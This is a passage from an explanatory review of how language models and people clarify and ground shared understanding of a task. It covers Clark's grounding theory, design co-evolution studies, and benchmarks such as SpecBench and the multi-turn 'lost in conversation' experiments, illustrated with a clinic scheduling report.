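All five models wrote worse code when they had to ask questions, and the drop was smallest with expert users. Novices got the worst code or tied for it, which Yang and colleagues attribute to models' difficulty in guiding people who can't state their requirements precisely. A language model with access to the reference answer played the novices, so real beginners, who have no such answer to consult, might struggle more. The models tested are also old now.

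### Drafting a specification with few questions

A model that helps design a whole program has far more to settle than it can ask about. Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Turning Intent into Specifications*, built a benchmark called SpecBench for this situation. The researchers work at Red Hat and IBM. (Hamblin, Song and colleagues (2026) use the same name for a separate benchmark about turning early software proposals into reviewed requirements.)

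SpecBench has 50 software projects, including a personal website, a clinic booking system and a tool for finding bias in other models. Language models play 48 invented users. One of them, Maya Chen, runs a small yoga studio, keeps bookings in a spreadsheet, and can't spend more than $20 a month. The agent receives a user's short proposal and a summary of the user's earlier conversation with a coding assistant about something else.

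In the first task, the agent must predict the user's answers to 80 multiple-choice questions about the design, such as how people should recover deleted files. It may first ask the user up to 5 or 10 questions, one per round. Even 10 questions taken directly from the list would cover only an eighth of it, so the agent needs to ask questions whose answers also help it predict others. The researchers leave out any design question the user has no preference about.

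In the second task, the agent doesn't see the list. It questions the user and then writes a specification in nine sections, from the main features to what the project will leave out. Three language models play the user and rate the result from 1 to 5 for coverage, precision, consistency, insight and readability. Insight means useful ideas that the user hadn't thought of.

Wang and colleagues compared their own agent, Buddy, with three existing coding agents. The table shows the share of cases in which predictions improved when the agent could ask 10 questions instead of none, the average number of questions it asked, how often it stopped early, and the average rating of its specifications.

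| Agent | Model | Predictions improved | Questions asked, of 10 | Stopped early | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddy | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 10.0 | 0% | 4.28 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 10.0 | 1% | 4.24 |
| Cursor CLI | GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 9.9 | 3% | 4.19 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 9.2 | 17% | 3.52 |

Wang and colleagues call Gemini CLI an overconfident solo developer because it stopped asking before it could predict the user's choices well. But it used 9.2 of its 10 questions on average, so stopping early can't be its only problem. It also gained little from the answers. *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn’t Code* (2026), a post introducing the benchmark, suggests that Gemini CLI was better at drawing conclusions from the old conversation than at asking new questions. Gemini CLI also ran on an older model than the other agents.

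Claude Code and Cursor CLI nearly always used all the questions they were allowed. That was reasonable in the first task, where they had 80 choices to predict. But when they wrote specifications, the later questions added little and sometimes made the result worse. Users also couldn't answer some of the questions. When asked about automated testing and release of code, a user might reply, "I don't think I use any of those things," and the agent has used a round without learning anything useful.

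Buddy is designed to save its questions for choices it can't settle any other way. It first drafts a specification and notes what it had to assume and what remains open. From these notes it builds a chart of 8 to 12 choices with four options each, an approach that comes from astronomer Fritz Zwicky's morphological analysis. For a personal website, one choice might be privacy, with four options: fully public, public with hidden contact details, password-protected, or invitation-only. Buddy's instructions restrict the chart to what the user would notice, exclude choices of programming technology, and require each question to be at most 50 words long and understandable to a non-technical person.

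Buddy then builds a profile of the user from the earlier conversation. The profile separates facts, preferences and firm limits, and supports each with a quotation or paraphrase. Three simulated users predict what the real user would choose. All three see a summary of the earlier conversation, but one also sees the full profile, one sees the profile with a random fifth of its items removed, and one sees no profile. If all three confidently pick the same option, Buddy adopts it. Otherwise, Buddy adds the choice to the list of questions for the user, whose answers override any prediction.

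For the clinic report, such a chart might include the period covered, the length, and whether to name patients. If the manager has always asked for one page, the three simulated users would probably agree on the length, but the manager would still need to be asked about naming patients.

Of the four agents, Buddy asked the fewest questions to write its specifications. Its rating was only 0.04 points above that of Claude Code, which used the same model, so it mainly saved the user time. The three simulated users run on the same model and read the same summary, so their answers aren't independent. All three could agree on a wrong answer because of a stereotype about what yoga teachers want. Claude Opus 4.6 also played a third of the "real" users and served as one of the three judges, which may have favored the agents built on it.

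The task in SpecBench is closer to building a specification than the one in MT-InfoSeek, because most of its design questions have no generally correct answer and the ratings reward new ideas. But each user's preferences were fixed before the agent asked anything.

### Using earlier sessions to ask less

Buddy treats past conversations as a source of answers. In *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants over many sessions, an assistant can likewise satisfy an unstated requirement by inferring it from earlier sessions or by asking a focused question.

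*Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a memory helps. A programmer who asks an assistant to "normalize" data may want the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or expressed as distances from the average. Someone who has always meant the second shouldn't have to explain it again. The researchers gave 12 models new requests from simulated users, with or without transcripts of five earlier sessions in which the same user had filled in similar gaps.

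With the transcripts, the share of requests that the models solved in their first reply rose by an average of 15.6 percentage points. The share they solved within eight turns rose by only 6.8 points, so memory did more to reduce the number of questions the models asked than to prevent failures. Claude Opus 4.8 went from solving 24.3% of requests to 60.3% in the first reply, but only from 88.0% to 90.0% within eight turns.

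Not all of this came from knowing the user. The next table shows the share of requests solved in the first reply under five conditions.

| What the model received | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier sessions | 2.3% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| Five sessions from other users | 29.0% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| Five sessions from the same user | 31.0% | 17.7% | 46.7% |
| The same user's sessions, stored with the memory tool mem0 | 11.7% | 9.3% | 18.7% |
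| The same user's sessions, checked first | 44.3% | 18.3% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.5 got nearly all of its improvement from strangers' sessions, perhaps because they showed what these requests usually leave out. GLM-5.2 gained another 12 points from the user's own history. The memory tool did worse than the raw transcripts. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the tool stores facts about a user, while the assistant needs a record of what that user's vague phrases turned out to mean.

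In the last condition, another model first checked whether the old sessions gave consistent evidence about the new request. If they did, it pointed the assistant to the most informative session. If not, it indicated what was still unclear. This helped all three models answer correctly right away, but their eventual success rates changed by at most one point.

The users in this experiment never changed their habits, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when an old preference no longer applies. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who liked a minimal design for a personal portfolio but wants a dashboard full of features for a large company. Similarly, the clinic manager's earlier reports may have been one page long because they went to the board, and the doctors may now want to see every slot.

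Remembering earlier work makes a question unnecessary only if it leaves the analyst sure enough of the answer. Suppose the manager's earlier reports were mostly about general appointments, and this raises the probability that the manager means general appointments now from 0.6 to 0.9. By guessing, the analyst would still lose 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, so a 10-minute question is still worth asking. But the analyst can use the earlier reports to make the question easier to answer, for example by asking "General appointments, as last time?"

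## Checking that both sides understood the same thing

The manager answers "Yes" to the analyst's question, "General appointments, as last time?", and the analyst gets to work. But if the manager is thinking of last month's report and the analyst is thinking of one from the spring that left out two of the doctors, they have agreed to different tasks.

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, and several colleagues studied how people guard against misunderstanding. They treat conversation as gradually adding to the parties' common ground, or shared knowledge. Grounding means establishing that the listener has understood something well enough for the purpose.

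### Presenting and accepting

*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) divides each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence that they understood it. The contribution is complete only when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes."

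The examples come from secretly recorded British conversations. In one, a man asks how much time Norman gets off, and the other says "pardon." The first man repeats the question, and the other replies, "oh, only Friday and Monday." The exchange took four turns because the first man had no good evidence that the other had understood the question until he heard a sensible answer. If the reply had been "about six hundred pounds a month," he would have known that the other man had misunderstood.

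Saying "Pardon" begins a repair, a move that fixes a problem of hearing or understanding. Sometimes a speaker notices that a repair is needed only after getting an answer. In another recording, a speaker asks who "evaluates the property" and is told that the surveyor does. The speaker then has to explain that the question was about who decides the price.

Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence a listener can give that they have understood, roughly from weakest to strongest. Suppose the manager says, "Late cancellations count as missed."

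| Evidence | What the analyst might do |
|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keep listening |
| A relevant next step | Ask, "And the slots nobody booked?" |
| Acknowledgment | Nod or say "got it" |
| Demonstration | Say, "So someone who rings an hour before goes on the list" |
| Display | Repeat, "Late cancellations count as missed" |

The other person also has to accept this evidence, but the exchange doesn't go on forever because people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. When a caller gives a book number as "F six two," the listener repeats it, the caller says "yes," and the listener says "thanks very much" and moves on.

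Repeating a book number is excellent evidence of understanding, because only the exact words matter. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) reports that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number they had just heard more than 70% of the time. But an analyst can repeat "late cancellations" perfectly and still think "late" means on the same day, when the manager means with less than 24 hours' notice. A demonstration is therefore often better evidence than a display that two people agree on a task, even though it is lower in the list.

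*Conversational Grounding* (Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on computer dialogue, uses similar grades. It labels conversations from two cooperative games by how firmly the players had established each piece of information. It grades repeating something back as high, "okay" as medium and simply moving on as low. Some replies could not be graded. In one example, a player asks whether a room has a chair, a doll on the table and refrigerators, and the other answers, "No it's not my room." That reply could be about any of the three questions, which is another risk of asking several at once.

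### How pairs settle on a name

In *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), eight pairs of Stanford students talked about 12 odd figures made from the pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. The partners sat on either side of a screen. The "director" had the figures in a particular order, and the "matcher" had to put an identical set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with a new order each time.

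One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating" with two arms out in front. By the fourth round, the director called it "the ice skater." On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and the number of turns they took fell from 3.7 to about one. In the second round, 55% of the figures needed only the simplest exchange, in which the director named the figure and the matcher accepted it. By the fifth, 88% did. The matchers put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

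Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that the pairs were relying on names they had already accepted together. Directors used fewer words toward the end of each round, when fewer figures were left to distinguish, but this drop shrank from 4.6 words per position in the first round to 0.4 in the sixth. If directors had only been telling the remaining figures apart, the drop should have stayed the same.

They explain the pattern by the principle of least collaborative effort, the idea that people try to minimize their combined work from the first words to the acceptance. A speaker may therefore save effort overall by offering an imperfect phrase and letting the listener help. One director said "the rabbit," the matcher answered with a doubtful "uh," and the director added that it was asleep. Preparing a perfect description of every figure would have taken longer, and most of the extra detail would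 have been unnecessary.

The order of the figures was set before the pair spoke, so the matcher only had to recover it. But the pair had to build a shared set of names as they talked, and another pair could have settled on a different name for the figure they called "the ice skater." The clinic's analyst and manager might likewise come to call slots in which a doctor has no patient "dead slots."

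Such names work less well for anyone who did not help choose them. Schober and Clark tested this in 1989 with overhearers, who heard the conversation but could not take part. Partners understood better than overhearers did, a result that Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) count among the theory's confirmed predictions. Overhearers who began listening after the pair had settled on its names had more trouble than those who listened from the start. A colleague who takes over the clinic report from a recording of the interview is in the same position, as is a language model that receives only the transcript, because neither can say "uh" when a phrase is unclear.

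### Speakers who think they have been clear

The psychologist Boaz Keysar and others object that people often start from their own perspective and take less account of what their partners know than this theory suggests. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), speakers tried to convey one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, then estimated whether the listener had understood it. They consistently overestimated how often they had succeeded. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not systematically make this mistake, so knowing the meaning alone doesn't seem to explain it.

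This result is compatible with Clark's account. Speakers who misjudge how clear they are need evidence from the listener even more, and the account describes how they get it. A director can start by describing the figure as it looks to them and adjust when the matcher hesitates. People may not need to work out what their partner knows at every turn, because ordinary memory can supply much of that information. For example, seeing the receptionist reminds the analyst of what the receptionist explained last week.

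Given this finding, checking only when something felt unclear is unreliable, because the manager is likely to overestimate how well "late cancellation" came across.

### What changes in writing

How people check also depends on how they communicate. Clark and Brennan describe eight features of a medium that affect grounding:

| Feature | Face to face | Telephone | Keyboard chat | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
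| Sharing the same surroundings | yes | no | no | no |
| Seeing each other | yes | no | no | no |
| Hearing each other | yes | yes | no | no |
| Receiving a message as the other produces it | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sending and receiving at once | yes | yes | no | no |
| Keeping turns in order | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rereading a message | no | no | yes | yes |
| Revising a message before the other sees it | no | no | partly | yes |

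In person, a listener can nod without interrupting. On the telephone they have to make a sound, and in a keyboard chat an "okay" may arrive in the middle of the speaker's next point. Clark and Schaefer cite an analysis of the British recordings which found that people explicitly acknowledged 36% of the answers to their questions face to face and 50% on the telephone.

When a reply is slow to arrive, checking every phrase takes too much effort. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people check understanding in larger installments when they write emails or letters than when they speak. The analyst would do better to email the manager one summary of the whole report than six single-sentence messages, but when they talk in person, it makes sense to pause after each sentence.

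A conversation with a language model most resembles keyboard chat, except that the model can produce a page in seconds, which the user still has to read. A long answer that covers every possible interpretation of the request may therefore look thorough but be a poor way to minimize the work of both sides.

### Checking the clinic report

The analyst now restates the task: "The report covers afternoon general appointments. It counts the slots in which a doctor had no patient, and splits them by cause: the patient didn't come, the patient cancelled late, or nobody had booked. Slots that reception refilled go on a separate line." The manager says, "That's right."

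This is a demonstration and far better than "got it," but the two of them can still understand its words differently. The analyst therefore adds some cases and says where each would go.

| Case | The analyst's answer | The manager's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A patient neither comes nor rings | "Didn't come" | "Yes" |
| A patient rings at 5 p.m. to cancel for 2 p.m. the next day, and the slot stays empty | "Nobody had booked," since the call came the day before | "No, that's late. It's under 24 hours" |
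| A doctor keeps a slot free for emergencies | "Nobody had booked" | "Leave those out. They're meant to be empty" |
| Reception refills a slot, and the replacement doesn't come | "Refilled" | "I hadn't thought of that" |

The call at 5 p.m. reveals a misunderstanding, and the emergency slot brings up something the manager knew but hadn't mentioned. The absent replacement is different because the manager hasn't decided what to do with such a slot. There was no shared understanding to check, so the two of them have to work out that part of the specification together.

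The patient who neither comes nor rings is a poor test, since an analyst with either idea of "late" would give the same answer. Bayes' rule shows how much a reply should change the manager's confidence. It multiplies the odds that the analyst has understood by the ratio

P(reply | understood) / P(reply | misunderstood)

Suppose the manager is 80% sure that the analyst means the same thing by "late," which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that an analyst who has understood says "got it" 98% of the time, and one who has misunderstood says it 90% of the time, because people who misunderstand seldom know it. Hearing "got it" then multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, which raises the manager's confidence only from 80% to 81%.

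Suppose the manager had asked about the call at 5 p.m. An analyst who has understood would answer correctly 98% of the time, and one who thinks "late" means the same day would do so only by a slip, say 10% of the time. The ratio is 9.8, so a correct answer would raise the manager's confidence from 80% to about 97.5%. If the manager asked about the patient who neither comes nor rings, the ratio would be 1 and the confidence would stay at 80%.

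How many cases to discuss depends on the purpose. Suppose a wrong definition of "late" would mean redoing 240 minutes of work. If there is a 20% chance that the definition is wrong, the expected loss is 48 minutes, so a case that takes a minute to discuss is well worth it. After a right answer about the 5 p.m. call, the expected loss falls to 6 minutes, and a second case about the same word would probably add little. The analyst should use the time to check a different word, such as "refilled."

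### Models in the place of a listener

A language model usually starts with less common ground than the analyst does. Skantze and Doğruöz (2023), in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, point out that common ground includes the reason for the conversation. Developers have often tested chatbots by asking people to talk about anything. When the researchers sorted conversations with Google's Meena chatbot by type, almost all were small talk. Conversations between Google employees whom the company had connected at random, also without instructions, were almost all small talk too, which suggests that the missing context mattered more than whether one of the speakers was a machine. The analyst knows that the report is for a clinic with idle doctors and a waiting list, while a model may receive only the words "a report of missed appointments."

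It would help if models did more to establish what they lack, but early ones did less of this than people. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each of that person's messages, GPT-3.5 received the conversation up to that point and wrote its own version of the next message. GPT-4 then labeled the person's messages and GPT-3.5's for clarifying questions, follow-up questions (which ask for more about something already clear) and messages that only acknowledged what the other person had said.

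The table shows the percentage of messages that fell into each category, first for the people and then for GPT-3.5.

| Move | Emotional support | English lessons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 → 10.8 | 12.0 → 11.6 | 8.2 → 1.7 |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9 → 1.1 | 16.6 → 5.7 | 6.1 → 1.8 |
| Clarifying question | 3.1 → 0.0 | 3.8 → 0.6 | 0.3 → 0.0 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain such moves. A plain average of the nine drops in the table is about 73%, which roughly supports their figure, but the individual drops vary widely. GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the English teachers did, and the people themselves rarely asked clarifying questions.

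The model also made these moves at different points from the people. Its agreement with them, corrected for chance, was about 0.11 out of 1 on when to ask a follow-up question and close to 0 on when to clarify. In the emotional support conversations, agreement between two people was only about 0.38, so a model that differs from one supporter isn't necessarily wrong.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested the explanation that Su and Cardie later suggested, that training discourages questions. They trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, first on examples of good replies and then on pairs in which one reply was marked as better. In the emotional support conversations, the examples made no clear difference to how much the model agreed with people, but the longer it trained on the pairs, the less it agreed with people on all three moves. The replies marked as better contained questions less often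 than the others (13.8% compared with 18.4%).

This training reduced follow-up questions from 20% of the model's messages to 16%, but raised acknowledgments from 12% to 19%. In a separate set of models, trained on people's real preferences, such moves became less frequent overall.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions and show understanding made it ask follow-up questions too often, in 42% of its messages compared with 28% for the human supporters. It asked few clarifying questions, and those came where the supporters had not asked any.

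### What happens in real conversations

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared records of people using OpenAI's models through WildChat and Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labeled each turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three researchers.

In conversations with the models, users clarified something in 6% of their turns and the models did so in 2%. The paper therefore describes models as three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, where the humans are the models' own users. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the low rate alone doesn't show that models ask too little. The collections also contained different tasks, so any direct comparison is uncertain.

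Other differences are harder to dismiss. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users rephrased their request or corrected a misunderstanding in about 23% of their turns with a model and 7% with a person. In 10.7% of WildChat sessions, the user began by retrying something they had tried within the past half hour.

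In Clark's terms, the models presented a great deal and left most of the repair to the user. A long answer sometimes covers what the user would have asked next, but the high rate of corrections suggests that the models' answers often didn't.

Early corrections and rephrasings predicted more of them. On WildChat, the chance that a user's first turn was a correction or rephrasing was 12%. When it was, the chance that the next turn was one too rose to 30%. On Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. This could mean that an early misunderstanding makes later ones more likely, or that some requests are difficult throughout. The records aren't enough to separate the two explanations, but either way, a correction in the first few turns is a good moment to stop and repeat the whole task back.

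Shaikh and colleagues also built Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. They trained a small model to predict from the opening message alone what the user would do next, then selected messages for which its prediction was confident and correct. A model being tested should ask a follow-up question if the user would otherwise have to ask one, and a clarifying question if the user would otherwise have to correct or clarify something. If the user was likely to do none of these, the model should just answer.

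The seven models tested, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They correctly handled 96% of the messages that needed no question but only 2% of those that needed one. Because about three quarters of the messages called for a question, a program that never asked anything would score about as well as these models.

The expected replies to some of those messages are debatable. For "What causes tailbone pain?", the expected reply is a clarifying question, although a list of common causes would be a reasonable start. The expected reply is based on what one user did after one answer, and the predicting model was only modestly better than chance across ordinary conversations. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54% when the same kind of predictor determined whether it should ask. That is a large improvement, but the benchmark favors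 this method because such predictors were also used to select its messages.

All these models are now old. Some newer ones ask more often, as GPT-6 Astra did in Li and colleagues' test with browser agents.

Acknowledgments from a model deserve particular caution. In the WildChat and Bing records, models acknowledged requests more than people did, often by repeating part of the request before answering it. The 2023 experiment found fewer acknowledgments, but it counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge. A sentence such as "I understand, you want a report of missed appointments" repeats the manager's words, and a model can produce it whichever meaning of "missed" it goes on to use. The manager would learn more by giving the model two cases, the call at 5 p.m. and the emergency slot, and asking where each belongs. If the model then writes a program to produce the report, the manager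 should run it on the same cases, because the model can answer correctly in conversation and still write a program that treats them differently.

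## Revising the task as new information arrives

The analyst and the manager now agree on what "late" means, and the analyst runs the figures for one month. Suppose the draft shows 60 empty slots. Patients missed 18, cancelled 6 late, and never booked the other 36. The manager had expected missed appointments to be the main cause. Since the waiting list keeps growing, the manager now wants to know why 36 slots stayed unbooked, and suspects that reception opens some of them only the day before. Although the analyst understood the original task correctly, the report now needs the date on which each slot became available, a column that neither of them had thought of.

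### Designers who change their assignment

Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, observed this in nine experienced industrial designers. Each worked alone for two and a half hours on a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train, thinking aloud. An experimenter had information sheets, such as client interviews and a passenger survey, and handed one over whenever the designer asked about its topic.

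All nine designers interpreted the assignment differently and kept adjusting it. After 26 minutes, one thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor and asked whether that was outside the assignment. The designer then learned that the train's toilets were also holes that opened onto the rails, and decided to change the toilets too. The designer's next idea was a container that would suck in litter and compress it. Another designer enlarged the task from a bin to a whole system, including how the litter leaves the train, and later cut it back, partly for lack of time. Five design teachers rated these two designs the best overall, at 6.6 and 7.0 out of 10.

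The clearest example of problem and solution shaping each other involved newspapers. According to various information sheets, newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents, passengers left them on luggage racks, cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway was thinking about recycling. All nine designers combined these facts into the idea of collecting newspapers separately.

Dorst and Cross describe what followed as the "co-evolution" of problem and solution. A designer notices a pattern in part of the problem and uses it to form part of a solution. Developing that solution changes how the designer sees the problem, so they restate it and check whether earlier ideas still fit. They repeat this until the problem and solution match.

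All 21 students who had done the same assignment in an earlier study had thought of the newspaper idea, so the information sheets must have come close to containing it. The designers were nevertheless convinced that it was original and would beat any competitor. They varied more in how they used the idea. Several added a newspaper bin to the litter bin, while one planned a rack on the end wall of each passenger compartment. Building a specification can therefore include both steps that almost anyone would take, which a test could score, and choices that depend on who does the work.

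It is less clear that starting from a solution leads to better work. Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, sorted the same nine designers by what they talked about while working. The three who concentrated on generating solutions averaged 5.9 for creativity and 4.6 overall, while the three who concentrated on the problem averaged 5.1 for creativity and 5.2 overall. One person can change the result in groups this small. The designer with the hole in the floor, who was in the solution group, scored 6.6 overall.

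An early attempt may help, whatever form it takes. Berry and Wing (1984) observe that some programmers succeed by first writing a specification and others by first building a prototype. Either way, someone thinks the problem through carefully a second time when writing the final program, and Berry and Wing suggest that this may matter more than anything else about either method. They argue this without measuring it, but it fits the clinic, where the manager could not be surprised by the 36 unbooked slots until there was a table to look at. This kind of revision seems to go with uncertainty. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that problem and solution regularly developed together in a design team, and that these episodes were associated with designers expressing uncertainty.

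So a draft can be a way to find out what someone wants, and at the clinic a quick draft also took less time than asking a question. But this only works if someone responds to the draft and its maker is willing to abandon it. Language models can write a draft in seconds, but several experiments suggest that they have trouble abandoning one.

### A task told in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took tasks that models can usually solve from a single message and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. One task is a school arithmetic problem about a boy called Jay. The last column of the table shows what someone could work out at each point.

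| Piece | What the user reveals | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question is how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight | None |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | None |
| 3 | He can make 20 snowballs an hour | None |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours, if he loses none |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour. A model that answered "3 hours" after the fourth piece of information would have to redo the calculation after the fifth.

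The experiment compared three conditions. In the full condition, the model received the original instruction. In the concatenated condition, it received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, to test whether splitting the instruction had lost any information. In the piecemeal condition, the simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a model could guess wrongly several times and still succeed.

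Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 instructions for six kinds of task. They ran each combination ten times, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The next table shows the models' average score for each task. The first four tasks have right and wrong answers, while the last two are scored for quality out of 100. Two models did not do the summaries.

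| Task | Full | Concatenated | Piecemeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Query a database | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Call software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Solve an arithmetic problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Write a caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarize documents with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The paper gives two figures for the overall loss. Its introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points, or 28% of the starting score. Its abstract gives an average drop of 39%. Laban and Hayashi got the 39% by comparing each model's piecemeal score with its full score on each task and averaging the results, which showed that models kept 61% of their performance. The source of the 90% and 65% is less clear. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, the scores in the table average 84% and 49%, so the introduction seems to understate the fall.

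Rewording explains little of this, since the concatenated scores averaged 95% of the full ones. When the researchers split 31 instructions into different numbers of pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with as few as two. But the same two models did no worse when they translated a document two sentences at a time, because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones. The problem seems to arise when a new fact can change the whole answer, as the melting does for Jay.

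Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the fall to unreliability. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score over ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. In the piecemeal condition, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. A user could therefore have nearly the same conversation twice and get a right answer only once.

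On tasks with right and wrong answers, however, these definitions make that conclusion more likely. A model that solves a task in all ten runs has perfect aptitude and no unreliability. If it solves the task in only three runs, its 90th percentile score is still 100 and its 10th is 0, so the whole loss counts as unreliability. The average scores better show how much worse the models did.

### Why the models did not recover

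In the programming and arithmetic tasks, models that answered early tended to do worse. Conversations scored 31 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so they may have waited more often on easier tasks. This comparison was impossible for the other four kinds of task because the models usually attempted an answer in the first turn.

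The models' answers also grew longer. Programs that eventually worked were 27% longer in the piecemeal condition than in the full one. Laban and Hayashi infer that the models kept building on earlier attempts and failed to remove assumptions the user had since contradicted.

The researchers added two conditions to see whether reminders would help. In one, the user repeated every piece in a final message, and in the other, the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn. The table shows average scores on the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong.

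| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Piecemeal | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Piecemeal, with a reminder at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Piecemeal, with one reminder at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final reminder recovered about half of the performance the models had lost. It contained the same information as the concatenated list, but GPT-4o scored 91% with the list alone and 77% when the reminder followed a conversation. The earlier turns must account for most of that 14-point difference. This is better evidence than the timing of first answers, because the researchers, not the models, decided what came before the list.

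Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users who are getting nowhere to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, and then paste its answer into a new conversation.

### Whether answering early is the mistake

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that it is reasonable for a model to give an early, provisional answer based on what a typical user would want, because people usually expect some reply straight away and training rewards models for giving one. The problem, they say, is that the simulated users never object to a wrong guess. If a model answers "3 hours" and the user only adds that snowballs melt, the user means this as a correction, but the model may take it as a sign that the answer was fine so far.

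Liu and colleagues divide success into working out what the user wants (the intent) and then doing it:

P(right answer | conversation) = Σ P(right answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum is over everything the user might want. For example, GPT-5.2 solved about 91% of the tasks in the tests when it had full instructions and 48.5% when it got them piecemeal. If it solves 91% of the tasks it understands and none of those it misunderstands, it understood the user in about 53% of piecemeal conversations.

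Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't close this gap, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That is true of the early turns. By the last turn, however, the user has revealed every piece of information, and models do well when they get the same pieces in a list. The conversation may still lack a clear sign of which earlier assumptions no longer hold. Liu and colleagues also point to a performance loss of about 60% that barely varies between models, but in Laban and Hayashi's results, models kept roughly 60% of their performance.

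As a remedy, Liu and colleagues place a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows a few rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with full instructions for the same tasks. One rule is to take facts only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's. Liu and colleagues tested this on the four tasks with right and wrong answers, and put the pieces in a logical order. The table shows the average scores.

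| Model | Full | Piecemeal | Piecemeal, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's full score, but the four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of the lost points for each model. Simpler methods helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A plain summary of the conversation brought its score to 54.7%, and the memory tool mem0 brought it to 56.5%. The mediator's advantage came from turning the user's remarks into a new instruction, since the model already had the facts.

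This result fits both explanations. The mediator gives the assistant a fresh request in place of the assistant's earlier answers, which is what Laban and Hayashi tell users to do by hand. No simulated user in these tests objected to a wrong answer, so the experiment can't show whether an objection would have been enough. Real users do object, but early corrections in the WildChat and Bing Chat records predicted further ones, so objecting doesn't always fix the problem.

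The result of the final-reminder test is harder to reconcile with the view that early answers are harmless. The user eventually spelled everything out, and GPT-4o still did worse than it would have with no earlier conversation. Early answers seem reasonable if the model can discard them or its software does. The models in both studies now have successors, and training on long conversations may have made the newer ones better at discarding early answers. Greater general ability alone did not help GPT-5.2, which scored lower than the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini when the task arrived piecemeal.

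Neither study tested a user who changes their mind. Jay wanted 60 snowballs from the start, and the user only added facts. If the manager first asks for figures by doctor and then decides that naming doctors would cause resentment, the analyst has to remove figures that were right to include at the time. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* found that models struggle with such changes too.

### From answers to working software

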